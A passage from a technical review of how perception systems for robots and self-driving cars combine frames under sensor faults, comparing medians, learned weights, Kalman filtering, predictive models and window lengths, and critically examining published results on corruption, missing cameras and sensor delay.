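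The tasks were lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin, fitting a square nut onto a peg, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. Jiang compared the two aggregates under a sensor fault only on the can task. The fault was a run of blank camera images, like those from a driver that fills gaps with zeros. Both aggregates faced the same starting conditions. A query is one request to the policy for a new prediction, and in the tests with two and three blank queries, the reported counts correspond to 200 attempts per aggregate.

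| Blank queries in every seven | Success rate with the weighted mean | Success rate with the median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two | 0.510 | 0.690 |
| Three | 0.120 | 0.185 |
| Four | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 1.00 to 0.51 with two blank queries is therefore due to the weighted mean. With the median, the robot succeeded in 48 attempts that failed with the mean, and failed in 12 that succeeded with the mean.

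The threshold of one half explains part of this pattern. With two blank queries in seven, good predictions had a majority at nearly every step. With three, steps with eight predictions sometimes had four bad ones, a tie that should occur at about a fifth of all steps. With four, good predictions almost never had a majority, and both aggregates failed every time.

The robot still failed in 31% of attempts with two blank queries, even though the median's guarantee held almost throughout. The guarantee only keeps the result within the range of the good predictions, and that range can include wrong actions. Jiang found that a policy given a blank image often proposed a wrong action inside this range, where the median cannot reject it and can be pulled towards one end. Overall, the median recovered 37% of the loss with two blank queries and 7% with three.

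Four other camera faults each lowered the weighted mean's success rate by at most 0.08: a single stale frame, motion blur, an object that intermittently covered part of the view, and a camera that froze for the length of a burst. One plausible reason is that a slightly old or partly hidden picture still shows roughly where the can is. These faults left little for a better aggregate to recover, and Jiang reports no median results for them.

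On clean images, the median changed the success rate by between −0.04 and +0.07, depending on the task and how often the policy made new predictions. None of these differences was statistically significant. The median's higher variance evidently did little harm, perhaps because predictions from overlapping stretches of the same movement share much of their error.

This experiment aggregates actions, whereas a perception system would aggregate estimates such as distances. The argument for the median still applies because it depends only on the values and how many of them are bad. Distances are easier to combine in one respect, because each has a single true value. A robot may have two good ways around an obstacle, and an aggregate of the two could steer it into the obstacle. But distances from old frames must be updated to refer to the same moment, while the policy's predictions already refer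 to the same future moment. The size of the benefit may also differ, especially since the blank-frame test covers one simulated task and one interval between predictions.

### Learned frame weights

A network can also learn how much to trust each frame. If it gives estimate eᵢ the weight wᵢ, the combined estimate is

Σ wᵢ · eᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The median of the seven distances with four zeros is 0. If the network detects the failed frames and weights them at 0.01 and the good ones at 1, the result is 30/3.04, or 9.9 metres. Learned weights can therefore tolerate a majority of bad frames. If the network doesn't detect the failed frames and weights all seven equally, the result is the plain mean of 4.3 metres.

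Giving bad frames low weights in an average does not provide the median's guarantee, even against a single bad frame. Suppose six frames read 10 metres and one reads 10,000. If the bad frame has a weight of 0.01 and the others have a weight of 1, the result is (60 + 100)/6.01, or 26.6 metres. A weight of zero would remove the error, but only if the network detects the fault.

*Quality Aware Network for Set to Set Recognition* (Liu and Yan, 2017) is an early example of learned weights in face and person recognition. It combines several images of one person by giving each a quality score. The network learns the scores from the identity of the person in each set, without labels for image quality, because giving poor images less weight makes recognition easier. However, this training doesn't directly teach the network to give low scores to kinds of fault absent from the training data. For example,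 a frozen camera may still deliver a sharp image.

*RCT-AD* (2026) reports that most driving models that combine frames don't explicitly assess the reliability of each observation. *RESBev* found that even BEVFormer-style attention mixed in corrupted features from the current frame.

A system that scores every frame still has to decide how to use the scores. *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about videos and rates the reliability of the frames it gives to each of its tools. Averaging the ratings worked worst of four methods, because one clean frame could hide severe corruption in the others. The system therefore rates a group by its worst frames. It beat a comparison system by 7.7 percentage points on clean video and 7.1 on corrupted video, so its advantage was no larger when there were bad frames to filter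 out.

*Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned alternative on robot policies like Jiang's. A network chooses one of the eight latest predictions for the current step. On a simulated task of fitting a leg to a table, averaging the predictions succeeded in 53.0% of attempts without sensor noise and 14.9% with it. The learned selector succeeded in 78.1% without noise and 63.4% with it. Its lead grew from 25 to 49 percentage points, so it helped with the noise as well as with the task itself.

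Unlike blank frames, this noise affected every frame and included an offset that stayed constant throughout each attempt, so a median would have had no clean majority to rely on. But the selector had trained on the same kind of noise, and Weng and colleagues did not compare it with a median. On a real robot, the selector did not complete the task reliably without a further learned correction to its actions.

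*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows that even when most data are bad, it is often possible to narrow the answer to a short list, then use a small set of verified data to pick the right one. With four zeros and three distances near 10 metres, the list would be 0 and 10, and a single trustworthy radar reading could be enough to choose between them.

The median can also make up for mistakes in recognising bad frames. Suppose a network finds and removes only two of the four zeros. The average of the remaining five distances is 6 metres, but their median is 9.8 metres, because the good frames are now in the majority.

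## Predicting the present from the past

A median or a weighted average treats the new frame as one more input alongside the old ones. A model can instead use the old frames to predict what the new one should show, and use the new frame only to correct that prediction. Mixing lets part of every bad frame into the estimate, as in the camera memory of Kim and colleagues. A prediction uses only past frames, so a bad new frame cannot affect it until the correction. The model could then accept only the parts of the new frame that agree with the prediction.

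### Predict and correct

The Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s to track aircraft and spacecraft, alternates between these two steps. Suppose a car is closing on the van ahead at 10 metres per second, and the car's laser scanner delivers ten frames a second. After the last frame, the filter estimated that the van was 40 metres away, with an error variance of 0.5 square metres.

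In the prediction step, the filter subtracts the metre that the gap has shrunk since the last estimate, which gives 39 metres. The van may have changed speed in the meantime, so the filter also adds, say, 0.5 to the variance, bringing P to 1.

The scanner now reads 38.4 metres. In the correction step, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards the reading:

estimate = prediction + K · (reading − prediction), with K = P / (P + R).

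R is the variance of the scanner's noise, which an engineer has to state in advance. With R = 1, the gain K is 0.5 and the estimate is 38.7 metres. The variance falls to (1 − K) · P = 0.5, so the next step starts from the same uncertainty as this one. Welch and Bishop (2004) note in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* that the reading gets more weight as R approaches zero and less as P approaches zero. The table shows how the same reading of 38.4 metres gets less weight as the stated noise grows.

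| Stated noise variance R | Gain K | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38.4 m |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38.7 m |
| 9 | 0.1 | 38.94 m |
| 99 | 0.01 | 38.99 m |
| Frame flagged as missing | 0 | 39 m |

A gap marked as missing data is therefore easy to handle. The filter skips the correction and keeps predicting, while its variance grows by 0.5 per frame. After ten missing frames, the first good reading gets 86% of the weight because the prediction has become so uncertain.

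The filter fails when the scanner develops an offset that the filter's model doesn't include. Suppose the scanner starts to read 10 metres too far while R stays at 1. Each correction closes half of the remaining distance to the wrong value, so the error is 5 metres after one faulty frame, 7.5 after two and 9.9 after seven. The filter's reported variance stays at 0.5 throughout, because neither P nor K depends on the scanner's readings. Setting R higher from the start only delays the failure. With R = 9, the gain settles at 0.21, and the filter follows the offset about as fast as the fading memory in the earlier example.

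The plain filter thus gives every reading the same weight, whether or not it agrees with the prediction. A rule that discards readings far from the prediction would have discarded the first faulty one, which was 10 metres off when differences of about 1.4 metres are normal. But it would also discard a correct reading of 29 metres if another car had just cut in.

### How RESBev corrects a predicted map

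*RESBev* describes an add-on that applies the same two steps to bird's-eye-view features. It compresses the previous map from 200 by 200 cells to a 25 by 25 grid, with 256 numbers at each point. It attaches 256 more numbers that encode how the car has moved and turned. A small transformer predicts the current grid, and a decoder expands it to a full map, B_pred.

For the correction, the add-on uses cross-attention. At each place on the predicted map, it looks for matching features in the map B_now, which comes from the current and possibly corrupted images. The result is

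B = B_pred + α · Attention(B_pred, B_now).

A small network calculates the gate α, which lies between 0 and 1, from the features that the attention step retrieved. The gate works like the Kalman gain but doesn't require anyone to specify the sensor's noise. However, attention weights normally add up to 1, so the attention step retrieves something even from a black image, and only a gate close to zero can keep it out. The network has to learn to prefer features that agree with the prediction, because the design doesn't guarantee it.

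Training uses pairs of consecutive frames. The current frame is always corrupted, and the previous one is randomly either clean or corrupted, so the network also learns to work from a corrupted history. It is trained to reproduce the features that a clean version of the current frame would have produced, and to give the correct final output. The training corruptions are fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack. Snow, darkness, noise, dead cameras and a third kind of attack appear only in the tests. Adding the procedure to BEVFormer lowers its speed from 2.7 to 2.4 frames a second.

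### Four ways to use the same features

*RESBev* compares prediction with mixing by giving four variants the same corrupted BEV features and measuring their IoU for vehicles, reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Variant | Uses past frames | Uses the current frame | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | No | Yes | 15.5 |
| Temporal attention, as in BEVFormer | Yes | Yes | 20.2 |
| Recurrent fusion | Yes | Yes | 22.3 |
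| Prediction | Yes | No | 30.1 |

The best variant uses only past frames. Both mixing variants, which use the same past frames plus the current one, scored 8 to 10 points lower.

It is unclear which model produced these numbers. The text names LSS, an early model that projects image features onto an overhead map, and describes the corruption as noise. But elsewhere in the paper, 15.53 is the average over five corruptions for SimpleBEV, a later and more accurate model, and 30.11 is SimpleBEV's score with the predictor alone. The corresponding figures for LSS are 9.96 and 26.67. A score of 30.1 would be an almost complete recovery for LSS, which scores 33.0 on clean images, but would leave SimpleBEV, which scores 55.7, still missing nearly half of its performance.

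Training may also explain part of the gap. The single-frame score comes from the unmodified model, whereas the predictor was trained on corrupted frames. The paper doesn't state whether the two mixing variants were trained the same way as the predictor. If they were not, the table compares training methods as much as ways of using the past.

### Fifty corrupted frames in a row

A system that predicts each map from its own previous output could carry errors forward, as recurrent memories can. *RESBev* tests this with LSS by corrupting every frame of a sequence and feeding each reconstructed map into the next prediction. In fog, the IoU was 28.4 after one step, 28.0 after ten and 27.9 after fifty. The largest decline under any of the ten corruptions was 2.2%, and the score did not fall with lost frames.

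This is good evidence against runaway errors, at least over fifty steps, but it's unclear how long those steps lasted. A 20-second nuScenes recording has about 40 annotated moments, too few for fifty steps. If the test used the images in between, it covered only a few seconds.

Every frame in the sequence was corrupted, so by the fiftieth step the system had no clean earlier frames to predict from. The information that kept the score stable at 27.9 must have come from the corrupted images or from what the network had learned in training.

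### History or a learned correction

The individual results for LSS make this question more pressing. The table shows its IoU at the mildest and harshest levels of six corruptions.

| | LSS alone | LSS with RESBev |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 13.9 → 6.6 | 28.5 → 28.3 |
| Snow | 17.7 → 4.8 | 28.4 → 28.3 |
| Dark | 11.8 → 5.4 | 28.4 → 28.3 |
| Noise | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.4 → 28.2 |
| Camera Crash | 14.2 → 5.6 | 28.4 → 28.3 |
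| Frame Lost | 15.2 → 7.3 | 28.4 → 28.3 |

With RESBev, the scores barely depend on how the images were corrupted. Camera Crash blanks one of the six views at its mildest level and four at its harshest, but the score falls by less than 0.1 points between the two.

The score didn't collapse over fifty corrupted frames, as it should have if the system were relying on a clean previous frame. Such reliance would otherwise explain this result, because the state of the current images barely matters if the system takes nearly everything from a good map of the previous moment.

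A learned correction would explain the fifty frames in fog or darkness, much as training on corrupted images recovered part of the loss in snow and blur. But such a correction could not find vehicles in four blank views. Earlier frames could fill in those views if the test blanked different ones at each step, but the paper specifies only that the views are chosen at random.

One blank view out of six cut the score of LSS alone from 33.0 to 14.2, although the other five cameras still showed most of the vehicles. Making the images 15% darker cut it to 11.8. Something besides the named corruption may have lowered the score in all of these tests, such as a difference in how the software prepared the images. A network trained on input with the same defect would learn to undo it, and every score would then rise to about the same level. This is speculation, but it would explain an otherwise puzzling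 pattern. Something similar may explain why the fusion detector BEVFusion, with RESBev, scored slightly higher in fog than on clean data (an NDS of 0.720 against 0.717).

Some direct evidence also points to a learned correction. BEVDiffuser, which cleans up BEV features without predicting them from earlier ones, raised BEVFormer's average NDS from 0.338 to 0.441 on the five corruptions that RESBev had trained on. RESBev raised it to 0.511. BEVDiffuser therefore achieved 59% of RESBev's gain without temporal prediction, and 67% on the five other corruptions. However, BEVFormer has its own memory, so neither result excludes the influence of earlier frames.

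The ablation in *RESBev* removes the current frame and keeps the past. With the predictor alone, LSS scores 26.7, and the current frame adds 2.3 points. The paper lacks the opposite test, which would retrain the same network on the same corruptions with a copy of the current map in place of the previous one. If LSS still scored about 28, the gain would come from the learned correction. If the score fell back towards 10, the gain would come from history. Another check, which needs no retraining, would be to swap in the past of a different drive at test time, as Tiwari and colleagues did with video memories. Separate scores for clean and corrupted histories would also help, similar to the current-only, recent-burst and history-only tests of Zheng and colleagues.

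### What no past frame contains

The test with lost frames is milder than its name suggests. It affects one, two or three of the six views, so at least half of the images are always genuine, whereas the hardest level of Xie and colleagues' Frame Lost drops each image with a probability of 5/6. The test also replaces each lost image with a picture from one of the other cameras instead of a black image. If it chooses the views afresh at every step, the chance that a given view is missing for ten steps in a row is only 1 in 1,024, even at the harshest level. A score that stays flat over fifty such frames is weak evidence of how well the system would cope with a dead camera.

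New objects are a more basic limit. *RESBev* acknowledges that its predictor cannot anticipate a car that suddenly enters the scene, and leaves such cars to the correction step. But that step favours features that match the prediction, and neither a new car nor a fault matches it. The car that cuts in at 29 metres poses the same dilemma, and a stricter gate makes it worse.

Average scores hide missed detections of cars that have just come into view. At two frames a second, a car that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 20 frames and is new in only one. A model that missed every car in its first frame would lose about 5% of its detections, but these could include the car the planner must react to most urgently. Scoring vehicles separately in the first second after they appear would show how much relying on prediction reduces accuracy.

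### Training with hidden cameras

A model can also be trained directly on missing input. In *M-BEV*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) hid whole camera views during training and taught the model to reconstruct their features. For each hidden view they removed both the current and the previous image, because a failed camera has no recent images either, so the reconstruction has to rely on the neighbouring cameras. Their fields of view slightly overlap the missing one. The method averages features from these overlaps across the two time steps and copies them into the left and right edges of the missing view. It fills the middle 76% with a learned placeholder, and a small network then estimates the features of the whole view.

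The table shows the effect on PETRv2, a detector that uses two frames, averaged over the loss of any one camera.

| | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras working, original model | 0.485 | 0.398 |
| One camera lost, original model | 0.429 | 0.312 |
| One camera lost, trained with hidden views | 0.447 | 0.337 |
| One camera lost, hidden views and reconstruction | 0.458 | 0.350 |

Together, the two measures recovered about half of the lost NDS. Training with hidden views contributed 0.018 and reconstruction added 0.011. Reconstruction without this training barely improved the score (0.432 NDS), so most of the benefit comes from training the detector to handle missing views.

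The results for the rear camera support the same conclusion. Without it, PETRv2's average position error for the objects it still detected rose from 0.75 to 1.02 metres. The other five cameras worked as before, so the missing images probably disrupted the detector's use of the good ones. After training, the error was 0.73 metres. Small and distant vehicles in the middle of the lost view remained hard to detect, as expected, because no other camera covers that area.

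The same masked pre-training raised PETR's score under Camera Crash in the tests of Xie and colleagues. It helped almost as much under Frame Lost, where NDS rose from 0.234 to 0.272. It also raised the scores for reduced colour (0.292 to 0.318) and motion blur (0.270 to 0.286). No image is missing in these two cases, so some of the benefit is general. *M^2-Occ* (2026) extends the recovery of missing views to models that label the space around the car cell by cell.

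### Training with missing frames

*Eyes Wide Shut* (Ploter, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, tests whether a model can learn to continue from its own past when its only camera fails. None of the work above tests this. The task is deliberately simple. The model has to locate the centre of each handwritten digit in videos where one to ten digits drift across a black image, 128 pixels wide, for 20 frames. Each digit keeps a constant speed of up to 5 pixels per frame in each direction.

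Ploter's model keeps a memory with a fixed number of slots. When a frame arrives, the model reads it into the memory and then updates the memory internally. If the frame is missing, the model skips the reading and performs only the update, much as a Kalman filter predicts without correcting. The fault is therefore a marked one, because the software needs some indication that there is no frame to read.

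In training, the first ten frames were always intact. Ploter dropped frames at random from the second ten, with a probability that rose from 10% to 86.6% as training went on. In the test, the model received either the whole video or only the first half. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true centres in the second half, presumably in pixels.

| | Ordinary training | Training with dropped frames |
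|---|---|---|
| One digit, all frames | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| One digit, blind | 42.2 | 1.54 |
| Ten digits, all frames | 3.27 | 3.63 |
| Ten digits, blind | 33.3 | 8.20 |

The practice made performance slightly worse in normal use and much better when the camera failed. A model that repeated each digit's last known position would be wrong by up to about 21 pixels on average, given the range of speeds. With one digit, the model trained this way did far better than that, so it must have learned to continue the motion. The ordinary model did worse, although its memory had followed the digit accurately until the frames stopped. It evidently had the necessary information but had never learned to use it without new input.

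Training with faults helped most when the model was tested on the same fault. In another experiment, Ploter cut each image into four tiles, treated them as four cameras and shuffled the order in which they reached the model. Shuffling raised the ordinary model's error from 0.76 to 23.7. Training with dropped frames limited the error to 4.0, and training with shuffled tiles limited it to 0.8. But when all the tiles went blank, the model trained only on shuffling had an error of 13.6, compared with 1.5 for the one trained on dropped frames.

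The digits are an ideal case for prediction because they never change speed and none enters the image after the first frame. The first half of the video therefore contains everything the model needs to predict the second half. Prediction is harder on a road, where a van can brake during the second without sensor data, or a pedestrian can step out from behind it.

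## Window length, delay and stale evidence

Adding frames to a window reduces random error, up to a limit set by the correlation between the frames' errors, but it also brings in older evidence. If the scene is changing, the oldest frames show a situation that no longer exists. A window can therefore be too long even when every sensor works, and a sensor that delivers its frames late makes the evidence even older.

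### The lag of an average

Suppose a car closes on a van at a steady speed v, and its laser scanner delivers a frame every Δ seconds. A frame that is k intervals old shows the van v · k · Δ metres farther away than it is now. The mean of n frames is therefore too high by the average of these errors:

vΔ · [0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)] / n = v · (n − 1)Δ / 2.

The mean of n frames gives the distance as it was (n − 1)/2 frame intervals ago. For ten frames at ten frames a second, the delay is 0.45 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the van is 9 metres nearer than the mean.

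A fading memory, h(t) = (1 − β) · h(t − 1) + β · y(t), also lags. Its evidence is on average (1 − β)/β frames old, so the memory in the earlier example, with β = 0.2, lags by four frames, or 0.4 seconds.

If the scanner's random errors are independent with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean is

σ²/n + [v · (n − 1)Δ / 2]².

As the window grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. The table gives the typical error (the square root of this sum) for σ = 1 metre and ten frames a second.

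| Closing speed | One frame | Ten frames | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 1.0 m | 0.33 m | 17 frames (0.29 m) |
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 0.95 m | 4 frames (0.58 m) |
| 20 m/s | 1.0 m | 9.0 m | 1 frame (1.0 m) |

A car can meet all three speeds within a minute, so no fixed window suits it.

Shifting old readings to the present removes much of the lag. Models that align their bird's-eye-view maps correct for the car's own motion, which is enough for a parked van. If the car and the van approach each other at 10 metres per second each, half of the 9-metre error remains. A system that also estimates the van's speed can correct for that too, but if the estimate is off by 2 metres per second, an error of 0.9 metres remains.

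### The lag of a vote

A majority vote keeps its old answer until more than half the frames in its window show the change. If a van pulls out onto a clear road, an 11-frame vote needs six new frames to detect it. The 50-frame vote of Feng and colleagues needs 26, which take almost 0.9 seconds at 30 frames a second. A pedestrian walks about a metre in that time, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 17 metres.

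These figures assume that the detector finds the van in every new frame. If it finds the van in only 70% of them and never raises a false alarm, an 11-frame vote takes about nine frames on average to reach the six detections it needs.

A vote tolerates faults because it needs a majority of frames to change its output, and this also makes it slow. In an 11-frame vote, a van that has just pulled out produces the same detections for its first five frames as a run of five false alarms, so neither changes the output. In general, a vote over 2m + 1 frames tolerates m wrong frames in a row and needs m + 1 right ones to respond.

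A system can use a threshold other than one half, reporting a vehicle whenever at least M of the last N frames show one. It then responds to a new vehicle after M frames, ignores up to M − 1 false alarms and keeps reporting a real vehicle through N − M misses. With M = 3 and N = 10, it responds within 0.3 seconds and tolerates seven missed frames. However, three false alarms within ten frames are enough to make the car brake unnecessarily, and the system keeps reporting a vehicle for seven frames after it has driven away.

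### A steady output can be wrong

Combining more frames usually makes the output steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. In the earlier muddy-lens example, the detector is wrong in 60% of frames, so its output flickers. An 11-frame vote flickers less but is wrong 75% of the time. A frozen camera can also produce a perfectly steady output, even when the scene has changed.

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, define steadiness and correctness separately. They add small modules to networks that process one frame at a time, which gives the networks a memory without changing their original weights. Write ŷ(t) for the output from the corrupted frame at time t, y(t) for the correct output and δ for the distance between two outputs. For a clip of τ frames, the two measures are

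corruption robustness = −Σ δ(ŷ(t), y(t)),

corruption stability = −Σ δ(ŷ(t), ŷ(t + 1)),

averaged over many clips and corruptions. Only robustness depends on the correct output. A network that repeats its first output forever has the best possible stability, zero, whatever happens in the scene.

#### How much weight steadiness can have

Training minimises a combination of the two:

Σ δ(ŷ(t), y(t)) + λ · Σ δ(ŷ(t), ŷ(t + 1)).

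The weight λ determines whether this rewards smoothing away real changes. If an output is a distance a from the truth, moving it to the truth lowers the first sum by a. The output has at most two neighbours, and its distance to each can grow by at most a, so the second part grows by at most 2λa. If λ is below 1/2, the correction always lowers the total, so smoothing the outputs of a perfectly accurate network cannot lower it.

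At the other extreme, suppose every output repeats the first one. Changing the later outputs by up to a distance a improves accuracy by at most (τ − 1)a and worsens stability by at least λa. If λ is above τ − 1, repeating the first output is therefore the best solution. Dutson and colleagues trained on clips of eight frames, so this limit was 7, and the output did become constant with λ = 8. They used λ = 0.2 in their tests with corrupted video.

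The lower limit protects only the ideal solution, so a network that cannot reach the truth may still lower its total loss by smoothing too much. The proof also requires δ to behave like an ordinary distance, which excludes squared error. With squared error, a small departure from the truth adds almost nothing to the loss, so some smoothing can lower the total even when λ is small.

#### What the modules do

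Each module applies a fading memory to the network's internal features or its output. In the better versions, a small controller network compares the current and previous frames and sets β separately for each feature at each moment. The module can then use mostly new evidence where something moves and mostly old evidence where the picture is corrupted. The most elaborate version also draws on neighbouring positions in the old features, so the memory can follow a moving object.

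Smoothing with a fixed β could make the output worse. The denoising network that Dutson and colleagues used estimates the noise in each frame and subtracts it. Because the noise is different in every frame, smoothing this estimate across frames left noise in the picture, which increased both the error and the flicker.

#### Steadier, but not always more accurate

The table shows results for the networks with and without modules. Depth error is a percentage of the true distance, and picture quality is in decibels (higher is better).

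| Corruption | Depth error | Frame-to-frame change in depth | Quality of denoised video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | 7.0% → 7.0% | 9.9 → 4.7 | 18.9 → 35.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 5.2% → 5.7% | 7.8 → 4.8 | 28.0 → 30.8 |
| Missing frames | 6.5% → 5.0% | 14.2 → 4.9 | 33.4 → 27.3 |
| JPEG compression | 5.7% → 6.5% | 7.3 → 4.9 | 29.0 → 32.2 |
| Impulse noise | 4.7% → 5.6% | 6.8 → 5.0 | 24.7 → 32.0 |

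The modules made the output steadier in every case, but depth estimates became less accurate under three of the five corruptions. Accuracy improved most when a random tenth of the frames were black, a fault where earlier frames contain the missing information.

The same fault made denoised video worse, lowering its average quality across frames by 6 decibels. Only a tenth of the frames were black, so the intact frames must have lost at least 3 decibels on average. The memory evidently spread some of the damage to them. Dutson and colleagues point out that an average over frames does not capture how jarring a black frame is.

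Unlike the original networks, the modules had been trained on each corruption, so part of the improvement may come from training rather than memory. A test with simulated weather separates these two effects.

| Denoising network | Rain: quality | Rain: frame-to-frame change | Snow: quality | Snow: frame-to-frame change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 152 | 18.6 | 262 |
| Original with modules | 28.6 | 58 | 31.3 | 59 |
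| Retrained on weather, single-frame | 32.2 | 71 | 34.3 | 67 |
| Retrained on weather, with modules | 32.6 | 58 | 35.2 | 59 |

Retraining the single-frame network produced most of the quality gain, and memory added only 0.4 decibels in rain and 0.9 in snow. The two versions with modules are equally steady in rain, but their quality differs by 4 decibels. The test used only two video sequences, each with left-eye and right-eye versions.

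The lag in seconds also depends on the frame rate. A memory with β = 0.2 lags by 17 milliseconds on the ordinary denoising videos, which had 240 frames a second, but by 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. Good results on these videos therefore do not show that the modules would suit a car.

### Delay as a fault

A late frame may be sharp, complete and accurate for the time it was captured. If a model uses a single frame from one sensor, the delay only makes its estimate out of date. Systems that combine frames or sensors can make a further error, because they rely on knowing when each reading was taken.

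Suppose a car drives towards a parked van at 10 metres per second, and its model compares two frames that should be half a second apart. If the newer frame is delayed, so that it shows the scene 0.1 seconds earlier than it should, the car moved only 4 metres between the frames instead of 5. A model that does not account for the delay still corrects for 5 metres, so the van seems to be driving away at 2 metres per second. If both frames are delayed by 0.1 seconds, the interval is correct and only the distance is wrong, by 1 metre. An uncorrected delay therefore distorts positions, and it also distorts speeds if it changes between frames.

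#### When a stale image is worse than none

A model that combines two sensors may receive views of the world from different moments. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, found this in ordinary operation at Zoox, a self-driving car company. In a 30-minute log from a busy scene, the camera or the laser scanner was sometimes one frame behind. The researchers then tested a detector with every camera image 0.1 seconds late and scored it using F1, which combines missed and false detections.

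| | Pedestrians | Cars | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors on time | 28.2% | 52.8% | 32.1% |
| Camera late | 6.3% | 36.6% | 14.1% |
| Camera late, trained with some late data | 26.8% | 52.1% | 32.1% |
| Camera ignored | 30.1% | 52.9% | 30.9% |

Ignoring the camera gave much better results than using a late image. The other sensors evidently provided enough evidence, and the damage came from the conflict between the late image and the laser points. The detector received the time difference between each laser or radar point and the image, but it had trained only on synchronised data and had not learned to use it. Including a little over 1% late data in its training was enough to teach it to do so. At around 20%, the late data lowered accuracy even when all sensors were on time.

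Fan, Zuo and colleagues recommend using a sensor's late data up to a maximum delay, such as 0.15 seconds, and ignoring the sensor beyond that. Ignoring the laser scanner does far more harm than ignoring the camera, so the right limit probably differs between sensors.

#### Late laser scans and late images

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) study deliberate delays, but their measurements also apply to accidental ones. They tested two detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, and a tracker, MMF-JDT. The table gives the detectors' mAP for cars and the tracker's accuracy score, which falls with missed cars, false alarms and confused identities.

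| Delay in frames | MVXNet | BEVFusion | MMF-JDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Laser scanner, 1 | 9.7 | 30.5 | 80.9 |
| Laser scanner, 3 | 1.9 | 30.5 | 81.3 |
| Camera, 1 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
| Camera, 3 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 |
| Both, 3 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 81.3 |

Delaying the laser scanner's data by one frame cut MVXNet's precision by 88.5%. The likelier cause is that MVXNet drew its boxes at the cars' old positions. Conflict between the sensors can hardly explain the drop, because delaying the camera made almost no difference and delaying both sensors was no worse than delaying the scanner alone. On the same dataset, Gao and colleagues count a car as found only if the overlap (IoU) between its predicted and true boxes exceeds 0.7. Under that rule, a box 4 metres long can be off by at most 0.7 metres along its length. At ten frames a second, a one-frame delay causes a larger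 error than that whenever the distance to the other car changes by more than 7 metres per second. MVXNet may have recognised most of the cars but placed them where they had been a tenth of a second earlier.

The tracker lost 73% of its accuracy when only the camera was three frames late, but almost none when both sensors were equally late, so the loss came from conflict between the sensors. Its score stayed at 80.9 even when all the data were five frames old, but fell to 32.4 when each sensor had a separate random delay of up to five frames. The score probably does not penalise a delay that both sensors share, so it cannot be used to judge whether the tracker's positions were current.

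A laser delay of five frames lowered BEVFusion's scores no more than a delay of one. Cars in motion should get farther from their old positions with every frame, so it is doubtful whether the test applied the longer delays.

Shahriar and colleagues also fed delayed laser data to a complete driving system in simulation. In one run the car hit an oncoming truck, and in another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. These demonstrations show that this can happen, but not how often.

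#### Earlier measurements

In 2023, Gao and colleagues delayed the sensor data in two older camera-laser trackers by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Delaying the laser data by 0.3 seconds cut the trackers' scores to about 40% of their clean level, while the same camera delay lowered them by only 10% to 20%. Camera delay harms MMF-JDT more than laser delay does, so the more harmful delay depends on the tracker. Gao and colleagues didn't test detectors because they considered detection insensitive to time, but the results for MVXNet contradict this.

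*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) replaced between 10% and 90% of frames with old ones. Accuracy fell in proportion to the share of old frames, whether they were scattered or consecutive. Models that treat each frame separately should behave this way, but the arrangement should matter for a model that combines several frames.

Correcting for a delay is harder than correcting for a sensor that has been knocked out of position. *Timealign* (2024) reports that methods designed for misalignment in space do not solve misalignment in time. A knocked sensor applies the same rotation and shift to every point, whereas a delay displaces each object by however far it moved in that time.

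#### A robot arm that looked too early

The sensor-lag test in *Alpha*, by Joy, shows how an experiment can miss the effect of delay. The stored history capped every lag at half a second, so all three severity levels tested the same lag. The language-model planner and the fixed-script planner each succeeded in all 15 attempts.

The block moved less than the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 centimetres as it settled, then lay still, so its position would not have become any more out of date. With the same lag and tolerance, the arm should start to miss objects that move faster than 7 centimetres per second, as they might on a conveyor belt. Joy notes that testing longer lags requires tasks with movement.

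### How much time a system can spend

The time available for gathering evidence depends on how soon an error becomes dangerous. In the automotive standard ISO 26262, this limit is called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines it as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time.

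Finding the interval is difficult in practice. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up but gives very little guidance on how. The 2024 paper adds that engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes their nominal performance, so it does not count the lag of a healthy window as a fault. But the lag still uses up the time available to respond. Suppose a van pulls out and stops 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, so the car must start to brake within 20 metres, or one second. If computing and the brakes need 0.3 seconds, perception has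 0.7 seconds, or seven frames.

Suppose the camera also delivers some black frames, which the detector classifies as a clear road. The table shows how many of these frames a majority vote can tolerate.

| Frames in the vote | Detections needed | Black frames affordable as the van appears | Black frames bridged once the van fills the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

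A longer window protects the estimate of a van that the system has already detected, but worsens the estimate of one that has just appeared. The last two columns always add up to six.

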